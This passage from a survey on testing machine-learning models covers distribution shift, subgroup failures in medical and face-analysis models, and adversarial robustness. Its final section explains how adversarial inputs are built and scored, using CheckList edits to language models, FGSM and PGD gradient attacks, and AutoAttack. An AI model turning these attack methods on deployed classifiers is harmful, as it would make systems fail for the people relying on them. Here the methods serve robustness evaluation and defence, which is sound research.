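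The theory also predicts a weaker linear fit when a shift changes the shape of the data clouds as well as their size. Plain Gaussian noise does this to photographs because it changes each pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same correlations as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This result supports the theory reasonably well, but it covers only one corruption.

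Camelyon17-WILDS is a more worrying exception because it is a medical task. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue from hospitals seen in training scored between about 50% (chance level) and 95% on tissue from a new hospital, so ordinary accuracy gives a buyer almost no information about performance there. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Miller and colleagues suspect that similarity between images from the same slide or hospital contributes to it.

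The linear relation is mostly compatible with the retraining experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, in which models with equal ordinary accuracy differed under stress. Miller and colleagues compare models across a wide range of accuracies, where a difference of 30 points can hide a scatter of two or three. D'Amour and colleagues compare models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so only the scatter remains. The line therefore helps to compare a weak model with a strong one, but is of little use for choosing between two strong ones. The speech models that Ginjala and colleagues retrained also fit this pattern.

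### Do corrupted images predict natural shifts?

Natural shifted data are expensive to collect, so testers would like to use corrupted photographs or computer-generated images instead. Taori and colleagues tested whether corruptions are a good substitute by running 204 ImageNet models through 213 test conditions. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs, so one explained about 6% of the variation in the other. Several models were unusually robust to corruptions but had no advantage on ImageNetV2.

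An average over many corruptions may hide a few useful ones. Robustness to changed brightness or blur was more closely related to natural robustness than robustness to most other corruptions was, but training on such images still did not help much with newly collected photographs. Whether training on distorted images helps also depends on the natural shift. On ImageNet-R, a test set of sculptures, paintings and other renditions, a method that trains on heavily distorted images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points, plausibly because distorted textures have more in common with paintings than with another batch of photographs.

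In 2020, the only approach that helped on several natural shifts was training on much more data, and it helped only slightly. At best, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. But two years later, *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) found three models that kept over 90% of their ImageNet accuracy under natural shifts, all trained on at least hundreds of millions of captioned images. None of the models with results on artificial shifts kept that much of their accuracy under those shifts.

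Accuracy under one kind of shift can be a poor guide to accuracy under the other. In their comparison, CLIP kept 93.8% of its accuracy under natural shifts and 67.6% under artificial ones, while a large network trained on 300 million images without captions kept 80.7% and 81.9%. A tester with only corrupted images would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for natural photographs. *SwordBench* later found that CLIP still had visible losses from severity 3 for Gaussian noise and from severity 4 for shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in poor light.

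### Results at one severity may not hold at the next

ImageNet-C's official score averages over severity levels, which assumes that a model's advantage at one level roughly holds at the others. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They made ten noisy versions of the dataset, increasing the noise in equal steps, and trained small networks on the clean images and the least noisy version, using more than 20 training methods. The table shows accuracy at three neighbouring noise levels for four of the methods. Each figure is an average over the method's three best models at level 4.

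| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |

CAD leads Mixup by 0.9 points at level 4 and trails it by 5.4 at level 5. The lead at level 4 is within the variation between models, so a cautious reading is that the methods tie there. They clearly differ at level 5, a small step further, and testing only up to level 4 would not have shown this difference. The level 4 scores are also slightly inflated because Li and colleagues used them to choose the models, but that can hardly explain a 30-point fall for ordinary training.

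Larger networks reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. Li and colleagues also adapted CLIP to new tasks and found that even a mild shift could reduce its performance more than that of models trained from scratch, if that kind of shift was rare in CLIP's pretraining data. For shifts that vary in severity, it therefore seems better to report the full curve of performance against severity than a single average.

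### Estimating the worst case from existing data

A hospital may want to know how a diagnostic model would perform under changes that no available dataset contains. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) estimate this by finding the part of the existing test data on which the model performs worst, considering only parts that resemble data from a plausible new hospital.

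Suppose that doctors might order a blood test more or less often, while the patients stay the same. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the variables $Z$ whose distribution must stay fixed, such as age and disease status, and the variables $W$ that may shift, here whether the doctor orders the test.
2. Choose the fraction $1-\alpha$ of the data to keep. A smaller fraction permits a more extreme shift.
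3. Train a helper model to predict the diagnostic model's loss from $W$ and $Z$.
4. Among patients with the same $Z$, select the fraction $1-\alpha$ with the highest predicted loss.
5. Average the loss over the selected patients, using their actual losses to correct the helper's mistakes.

The helper makes predictions only for patients outside its own training data. In symbols, the method estimates

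$$R_\alpha = \sup_h \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z) \mid Z\big] = 1-\alpha$$

where $\mu$ is the expected loss for given $W$ and $Z$, and $h$, between 0 and 1, marks who is selected. The condition on the right keeps the mix of patients fixed.

For example, suppose that 20% of patients in every age group get the test, and that the model is wrong on 30% of those patients and 5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 10%. The worst 40% of each group consists of all the tested patients and an equal number of untested ones, and the error rate on them is 17.5%. This figure estimates the model's error rate at a hospital that tests half its patients.

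Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst-case selection reached the second hospital's rate when it kept 39% of the data, and the accuracy it predicted was close to the model's real accuracy at that hospital. This is encouraging, but it is a single check within one health network. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

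The method can't estimate performance on cases missing from the data, so emergency department records can't be used to estimate how well a model would do in intensive care. Estimates for very small fractions also need a lot of data. How large a shift to allow is a matter of judgement, and without a limit the worst case can be absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) describes a worst case in which doctors test all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones.

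In *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) search for the smallest change to the data that would raise a model's loss to a level the tester has set as unacceptable. The change can alter both the examples and their weights, so it can represent faulty measurements and a new mix of patients at once. The tester also sets how heavily each kind of change counts toward the total size of the change, and the result depends on those settings.

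### Limiting a shift by Wasserstein distance

Calling a change "small" requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into another. With squared distances, as in the test bench below, it is

$$W_2^2(P,Q) = \min_{\pi} \int \lVert x-y \rVert^2 \, d\pi(x,y)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans for moving the mass of $P$ onto $Q$.

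Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, use the Wasserstein distance to test models whose inner workings are hidden. They describe their method as keeping the data within a set distance of the original, but in the procedure they work out, the tester chooses a new average for some feature and the method finds the closest dataset with that average. For a simple average, the method adds the same amount to every value. To raise the mean age from 38 to 43, it makes each person five years older, so the Wasserstein distance is five years. To change the average brightness of images, it adds a constant to every pixel.

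The brightness shift was tested on a small network that classified pictures of clothing with 91% accuracy. The strongest brightening changed almost 20% of its answers, while darkening had little effect. On census data, shifting age or years of education changed nearly 10% of predictions about who earns over $50,000 a year.

These are counts of changed answers, not errors, because nobody knows the true income of a person whom the method has made five years older. Some of the changes may be correct. The invented people may also be less realistic than a small distance suggests, since the method increases age without changing occupation or marital status.

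Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes also found that raising the average capital gain in the census data made the model's rates of high-income predictions for women and men look more equal, although the model had not changed. Someone who wanted to hide a bias could choose such a shift.

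## How are weak subgroups found and measured?

The simplest subgroup tests use attributes that the test set already records, such as age or camera model. From the group accuracies $A_g$, the tester can calculate worst-group accuracy and the gap between groups:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g A_g, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_g A_g - \min_g A_g$$

It helps to report both worst-group accuracy and the gap between the best and worst groups. A developer can close the gap without helping any group by making the model worse on its best one, but this doesn't raise worst-group accuracy. A worst-group accuracy of 70% could come from a task that is hard for every group or from a model that gets 99% right on all the others, and the gap distinguishes these cases.

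Both numbers depend on how finely the tester divides the data. A group's accuracy is a weighted average over its parts, so at least one part must score no higher than the whole group. Splitting groups further can therefore lower worst-group accuracy but never raise it, and figures from tests with different numbers of groups aren't directly comparable.

### Equal AUC, unequal errors

Many medical models give each patient a risk score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often summarise such a model's performance by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Clinics usually act on the scores by following up every patient above a fixed threshold, but AUC does not depend on where that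 threshold is set.

Here are invented scores for two groups of eight patients, with a threshold of 50:

| | Sick patients' scores | Healthy patients' scores | AUC | Sick patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 90, 80, 70, 55 | 60, 52, 35, 30 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Group Q | 65, 55, 45, 30 | 35, 27, 10, 5 | 0.94 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Every score in group Q is 25 points lower than the matching score in group P. The ranking within each group is therefore the same, and in both groups a sick patient scores higher than a healthy one in 15 of the 16 possible pairs. Accuracy is also 6 out of 8 in both groups. But the model misses half of the sick patients in group Q and none in group P. To detect this difference, the tester needs the rate of each kind of error in each group.

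*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case in a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays. The model had an overall AUC of 0.994, and its AUCs for different fracture types did not differ significantly. At the threshold chosen for use, it found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of subtle ones. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four of them.

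The groups with more misses can also differ from those with more false alarms. In a study of breast X-rays, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, the model was more likely to miss abnormalities that appeared as distorted tissue structure, while breast density affected false alarms but not misses.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known test of this kind. It tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Existing collections of faces contained few darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows the percentage of faces each program got wrong.

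| | Everyone | All women | All darker-skinned people | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 10.7 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 0.3 |

The largest errors appear only when the tester combines gender and skin type. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but its error rate was 0.7% for darker-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women.

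Image quality was another possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had consistent, high-resolution portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. In that sample, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no other errors. This makes image quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that skin tone itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be associated with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

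### Hidden stratification

The testers in *Gender Shades* knew which groups to compare. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues study what they call hidden stratification, where one label covers several subtypes that nobody has recorded. The label "lung cancer", for example, includes tumours that look different and carry different risks.

The researchers first demonstrated the problem on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network on only the broad labels and measured its accuracy on each narrow class. Some narrow classes scored more than 30 points below their broad class. Any division of a test set produces some differences by chance, so they also shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class. The variance between these random groups was on average 66% lower than between the real narrow classes, so chance can produce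 some of the spread but not most of it.

They then removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the broad class of marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountain pictures similarly lowered accuracy by 17 points on mountains and by 5 on their broad class.

A model's performance on a subgroup can also depend on how easy the condition is to see, as well as on its rarity and the quality of its labels. On a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a model had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, although the implants were much rarer. Metal is very easy to see on an X-ray, and the original labels had missed 40% of the joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap matters much to patients,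 because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

Their most serious example concerns pneumothorax, a condition in which air around the lung can make it collapse. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so these were the untreated, dangerous cases. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. A more representative sample of diagnosed patients would not have exposed the fault, because many diagnosed patients have already been treated.

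### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

The radiologist found the drains by eye, which takes expert time and can easily miss rare patterns. Slice discovery automates part of this search. (A slice is a subgroup whose members share something that a person can recognise.) The method in *Domino* (2022) works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled images that it did not see in training, and record its mistakes.
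2. Turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Domino uses a network such as CLIP for this.
3. Cluster the images by their embeddings and by the model's errors at the same time, so that a cluster contains images that look alike and that the model tends to get wrong.
4. Describe each cluster in words. Because CLIP also produces embeddings for text, a program can look for the phrase whose embedding best matches the cluster. A person can also look at the images and write a description.

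The choice of embedding limits what a search can find. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simpler method that clusters images by the tested model's own internal features and then compares error rates. It worked well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, but it barely separated the subtypes on the bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that a network learns during training to ignore details that seem irrelevant to its task, so its features may no longer contain the detail that explains a failure.

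### How often are the discovered groups real?

A cluster full of errors does not prove that the model is weak on everything that fits the cluster's description. Suppose a cluster contains 20 pictures of giraffes behind fences, and the model missed the giraffe in most of them. The algorithm is designed to find errors, so it may have selected the failures and left out a hundred similar pictures that the model got right.

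*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this happens. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and asked 15 computer science students to describe the weak group represented by each of several sets of 20 images. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then gathered other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on all pictures of that object.

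| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Without any slice discovery, the students were correct about a third of the time. Domino roughly doubled their success rate, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its clusters were still wrong.

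Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the images in a cluster. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Three students saw each cluster, but all three described the same group for only a quarter of the clusters. Johnson and colleagues also dropped 44 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find 15 matching photographs. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare groups, which are often the ones testers most want to find.

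A discovered group is best treated as a guess and tested by measuring the model's accuracy on new images that fit the description, including those it gets right.

### Finding biased concepts with ConceptScope

Domino starts from a model's mistakes on test images, so it can't reveal that the model depends on the beach if every test picture of a turtle shows one. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) starts from the training data instead. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of the pictures of leatherback sea turtles are on a beach and 15% are underwater.

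ConceptScope first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's embeddings as much longer lists in which most entries are zero. Each entry then tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sand or a shell, which Choi and Lim call a concept. The network also shows roughly where in the image the concept appears. ConceptScope can therefore cover up a concept $c$, or cover up everything else, and check how well the picture still matches its class $y$:

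$$N(c,y) = \operatorname{avg}_x \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without } c)}, \qquad S(c,y) = \operatorname{avg}_x \frac{P(y \mid \text{only } c)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here $P$ is CLIP's similarity score between the image and the class name, and the averages are over all images $x$ in the class. $N$ is large if the class is hard to recognise without the concept, and $S$ is large if the concept is nearly enough by itself to recognise the class. Concepts with an unusually high average of $N$ and $S$ are "target" concepts, such as a turtle's shell. The rest are context. Context that appears unusually strongly in a class, such as the beach, is a "bias" concept.

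A model may or may not rely on a bias concept found in the data. To check, Choi and Lim divided the ImageNet test images of each class into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than their average in the training images, and ran 34 trained models on all four. Accuracy was generally highest when both concepts were strong, followed by only the target strong, only the bias strong, and both weak. The drop between the first two groups is the most informative, because the object is clearly present in both and mainly the context differs. Accuracy on images with a weak target may be lower simply because those images are harder, for instance because the object is small.

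On benchmarks with known biases, Choi and Lim measured how many of the ten images most strongly linked to a bias contained it. On NICO++, a set of objects in varied surroundings, ConceptScope scored 73–74%, compared with 24% for Domino and 60–67% for the best earlier method. These results show that ConceptScope can find biases that are already labelled, but not how many of its new discoveries correspond to real weaknesses, which Johnson and colleagues tested for the older methods. ConceptScope also inherits CLIP's blind spots, and Choi and Lim expect that medical images would need a sparse autoencoder trained on such images.

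### Do better models also do better on minorities?

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested whether models with higher overall accuracy are always better on small groups too. If they were, developers could improve the weak groups just by improving the average. The researchers trained 500 models on each of six image datasets, typically with 90% of the training images from a majority group and 10% from a minority. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the minority against its accuracy on the majority, the points formed a curve they call a moon shape.

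The curve was strongest in datasets with a spurious correlation, where a feature such as the background tended to occur with the label without causing it. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. A model can do well on the majority by learning the background, but it will then misclassify a cat in a garden. In part of the range, models with higher majority accuracy consistently had lower minority accuracy.

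Choosing a model by its average accuracy can favor one that does worse on a minority group. Suppose one model gets 90% of the majority and 50% of the minority right, and another gets 95% and 30%. If the majority makes up 90% of the data, the second model has higher average accuracy, at 88.5% compared with 86%. If both groups were equally common, it would have lower average accuracy, at 62.5% compared with 70%.

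Liang and colleagues tested whether the correlation causes the curve by varying the correlation's strength while keeping the number of training images and the size of each class and group fixed. A stronger correlation produced a more pronounced curve. In datasets without a spurious correlation, the relation was a straight line after the probit transform, as Miller and colleagues had found for many distribution shifts. On ImageNet, Choi and Lim found that models that did better on typical pictures also tended to do better on the most unusual ones. Improving a model's overall performance therefore often helps minority groups, but developers can't count on this when the data contain a strong spurious correlation.

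Shortcuts also interfere with estimating accuracy from how often different models agree, a method that needs no labels. Liang and colleagues found that these estimates were too high when there was a spurious correlation, probably because the models relied on the same shortcut and made the same mistakes.

### Objections to group comparisons

A tester who examines enough groups will find one that looks weak by chance. Shuffling the group labels, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did, shows how much performance can be expected to vary between groups by chance. A later section covers the statistical corrections. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises defining the important subsets within the test dataset and recording the information needed to identify them. This makes it harder to choose convenient groups afterwards. Defining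 subsets in advance would not have helped with the chest drains, which nobody had thought to record. The best way to check a group discovered afterwards is to test the model on new data.

Others object to the categories themselves. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, but they acknowledge that their six-point scale is coarse and has more steps for lighter skin. They merged the six types into two because a label based on a photograph could easily be off by one step. Their gender labels were also binary and based on names, titles and appearance. Coarse categories average over different people, and random labelling errors mix the groups together, so both mostly make a test less sensitive. A large gap between coarse groups is therefore still good evidence of a problem, but there may be large differences within the groups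 even when the gap is small.

It is harder to establish the cause of a gap, because attributes such as age, race and breast density are related. A model might do worse on one racial group because that group differs in age from the others, and comparing one attribute at a time would not reveal this.

Testers tend to examine the groups they have labels for. According to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, much fairness research on language focuses on gender partly because gender labels are easier to obtain. In medical imaging, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the failures that matter to patients don't always match the attributes developers have recorded. Slice discovery can find some unlabeled groups, but only if the missing attribute is reflected in the data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that some subtypes of a disease probably look identical on an image, so clustering the images could not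 separate them.

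## How are adversarial inputs made and scored?

Testers can alter individual inputs with fixed edits, which give matched pairs, or search for edits that make the model fail.

### Scoring matched pairs

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. Two of its tests compare a model's output on a text with its output on an edited copy. In an invariance test, the edit should not change the output, such as when one place name replaces another in a tweet to an airline. In a directional test, the output may change in only one direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the model rate it as more positive. The team ran both tests on unlabelled tweets.

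The score is the failure rate, the share of pairs that break the rule. A model fails an invariance pair if its answer changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. Without that margin, a tiny change in probability that switches the label would count as a failure. The table shows failure rates for three commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative, as of late 2019.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
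|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

CheckList also includes short sentences with known labels, each testing one skill. A version of BERT trained on film reviews was right on 91.5% of the review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

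In a small trial, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those with CheckList's list of skills and its sentence templates found an average of 6.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those with neither.

Testing with fixed edits measures how often a typical edit causes a failure, but not how many inputs fail under at least one possible edit. Microsoft's 5.6% failure rate for typos could mean that 5.6% of the tweets fail under every possible typo and the rest under none. It could also mean that every tweet fails under about one typo in 18, in which case someone who tried every typo could make every tweet fail. Ribeiro and colleagues accordingly list worst-case security problems among the things CheckList does not cover.

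### Threat models and robust accuracy

If $\Delta$ is the set of alterations that the threat model allows, then for a classifier $f$ and examples $x$ with correct labels $y$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\Big]$$

The term in braces counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is 0 if any allowed alteration $\delta$ produces a wrong answer, and the expected value averages these minimums over all examples. The allowed alterations include leaving the input unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

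For images, $\Delta$ usually contains all changes up to a size $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, no single colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed $\epsilon$. A common choice for small photographs is an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

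A robust accuracy figure means little without the limit on how much the attack can change the input. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one training method gave a robust accuracy of 46.95% at a limit of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

The attacker's knowledge, the other part of the threat model, isn't in the formula because a harmful alteration exists whether or not anyone can find it. Knowledge does affect the search, since a white-box attacker can inspect the whole model while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Croce and colleagues assume full knowledge, which usually brings the measured score closer to the true one.

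### Searching with gradients

Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss, a number that is large when the model is badly wrong. For each value in the input, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how steeply the loss would rise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full allowance in its harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

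For example, a linear classifier with two features might compute the score $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.1$ and answer "positive" if the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.2, so the classifier correctly answers "positive". An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\epsilon = 0.05$ lowers $x_1$, because its weight is positive, and raises $x_2$, because its weight is negative. The new input (0.45, 0.35) scores 0.90 − 1.05 + 0.1 = −0.05, so the answer is now wrong.

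The score fell by 0.25, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes, 2 + 3. This sum grows with the number of features, which helps explain why tiny changes to an image can lower the score so much. If a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and every weight has size 0.01, the FGSM step lowers the score by about 30.7$\epsilon$.

For a linear classifier, this one step is the worst the attacker can do under the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that looked harmful at the start may stop being harmful halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

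$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

$\Pi$ moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. In the example above, steps of 0.02 lower the score from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0. The third step would move each feature 0.06 from its starting value, so $\Pi$ reduces that distance to 0.05, and the attack ends at the same point as FGSM. Testers often repeat the search from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck.

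### A weak search gives a high score

An attack that finds a harmful alteration shows that the model fails on that example. If the attack finds none, the model may be robust or the search may have been too weak, so the share of examples that survive an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Computing the exact value is impractical for large networks, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer.

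Some defences make adversarial inputs harder to find without making the model much more robust. If a network rounds its inputs to a few levels, for instance, a small change usually doesn't affect the output. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow, even though nearby inputs may still fool the model.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes this problem in the defence it proposes, an added component that makes abrupt choices between classes. Wang warns that a standard attack on it would give "a false sense of security". He also generates attacks on related models with usable gradients, including the original classifier without the component, and tests whether those attacks fool the defended model.

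### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

By 2020 there were thousands of papers on adversarial robustness, and many of their scores were too high. Croce and colleagues responded with RobustBench, a leaderboard on which every model faces the same attack. They use AutoAttack, which runs four searches in turn:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the usual training loss.
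2. The same search with a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct label and its rivals. Multiplying all of the model's scores by a constant does not affect this loss.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box search that needs no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four searches in sequence, each only on the examples that the earlier ones failed to break. An example counts toward the model's robust accuracy only if all four fail. Testers don't have to tune any settings, which removes one common cause of weak attacks. For almost all the models that Croce and colleagues checked, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper reported.

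RobustBench excludes three kinds of model on which AutoAttack could be misleading: those whose gradients are generally zero, those whose answers are partly random, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every input. A warning flag marks other doubtful results. Researchers can also submit attacks designed for a particular model, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The table gives some RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026.

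| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Neural ODE defence (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

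The Neural ODE defence adds a component to an earlier model whose robust accuracy was 66.56%. Under AutoAttack, the new model appeared almost five points more accurate. But when testers also tried images altered to fool the earlier model, the new model's accuracy fell to 64.20%, below the earlier model's. MeanSparse would rank first on the leaderboard under AutoAttack alone, but an attack adapted to it moved it to second place. A standard attack is therefore a good minimum, but a new kind of defence also needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

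Most of the successful entries use adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. The best result on this test was 65.87% when RobustBench began in late 2020. The current leader, from a 2024 paper, scores 73.71% and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It still fails on more than a quarter of the test images when an attacker may change each colour value by 3%. The top entry for CIFAR-100, which has narrower classes, reaches only 42.66%.

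Robust models also tend to lose ordinary accuracy. The size of the loss is hard to judge from the RobustBench leaderboard, which rarely shows the same network with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up ordinary accuracies for 186 RobustBench models. Where he could match the architecture exactly, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet (at 4/255). He also compares the models with the best ordinary classifier published for each dataset. Those gaps are larger, partly because the best classifiers use better architectures. The loss varies a lot between models. One CIFAR-10 entry that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one has 95.19% ordinary accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

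### Proving a lower bound

A certified method proves that no allowed alteration can change the answer. In the linear example, the score can't fall by more than 5$\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon = 0.03$ it stays at or above 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 and the answer remains "positive". For a neural network, one approach starts from the allowed range of inputs and calculates the range of values that each layer could produce. The example passes if the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest.

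These ranges are usually wider than necessary, and the excess can build up from layer to layer, so the proof may fail even when no harmful alteration exists. The share of examples with a proof is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave such bounds out of their main scores because they are often far too low, especially for networks not trained for certification.

One network on the leaderboard did have such training. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its measured robust accuracy is 32.64%. The true value is therefore known to within 0.4 points, but the network's ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%.

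### Valid edits in text, files and tables

A slightly altered photograph is still a photograph and nearly always shows the same thing, but this doesn't hold for most other data. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that image attacks rely on inputs made of continuous numbers that can change independently. A sentence consists of separate words, and changing one can reverse the sentence's meaning. A malicious program must still run after the attacker edits it. The classifier may also see only a summary of the program, such as its length and the libraries it loads, and an attack on that summary can produce a combination of values that no real file has.

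One toolkit edits the original object rather than a summary of it. The tester lists the permitted changes and any rules that connect different features, and the program searches for a sequence of changes that makes the model fail. In one test, a classifier had 92% ordinary accuracy and 19% accuracy on working adversarial inputs. Training it on altered summaries, which are unrealistic attacks, raised its accuracy on the working adversarial inputs only to 29% and lowered its ordinary accuracy to 82%.

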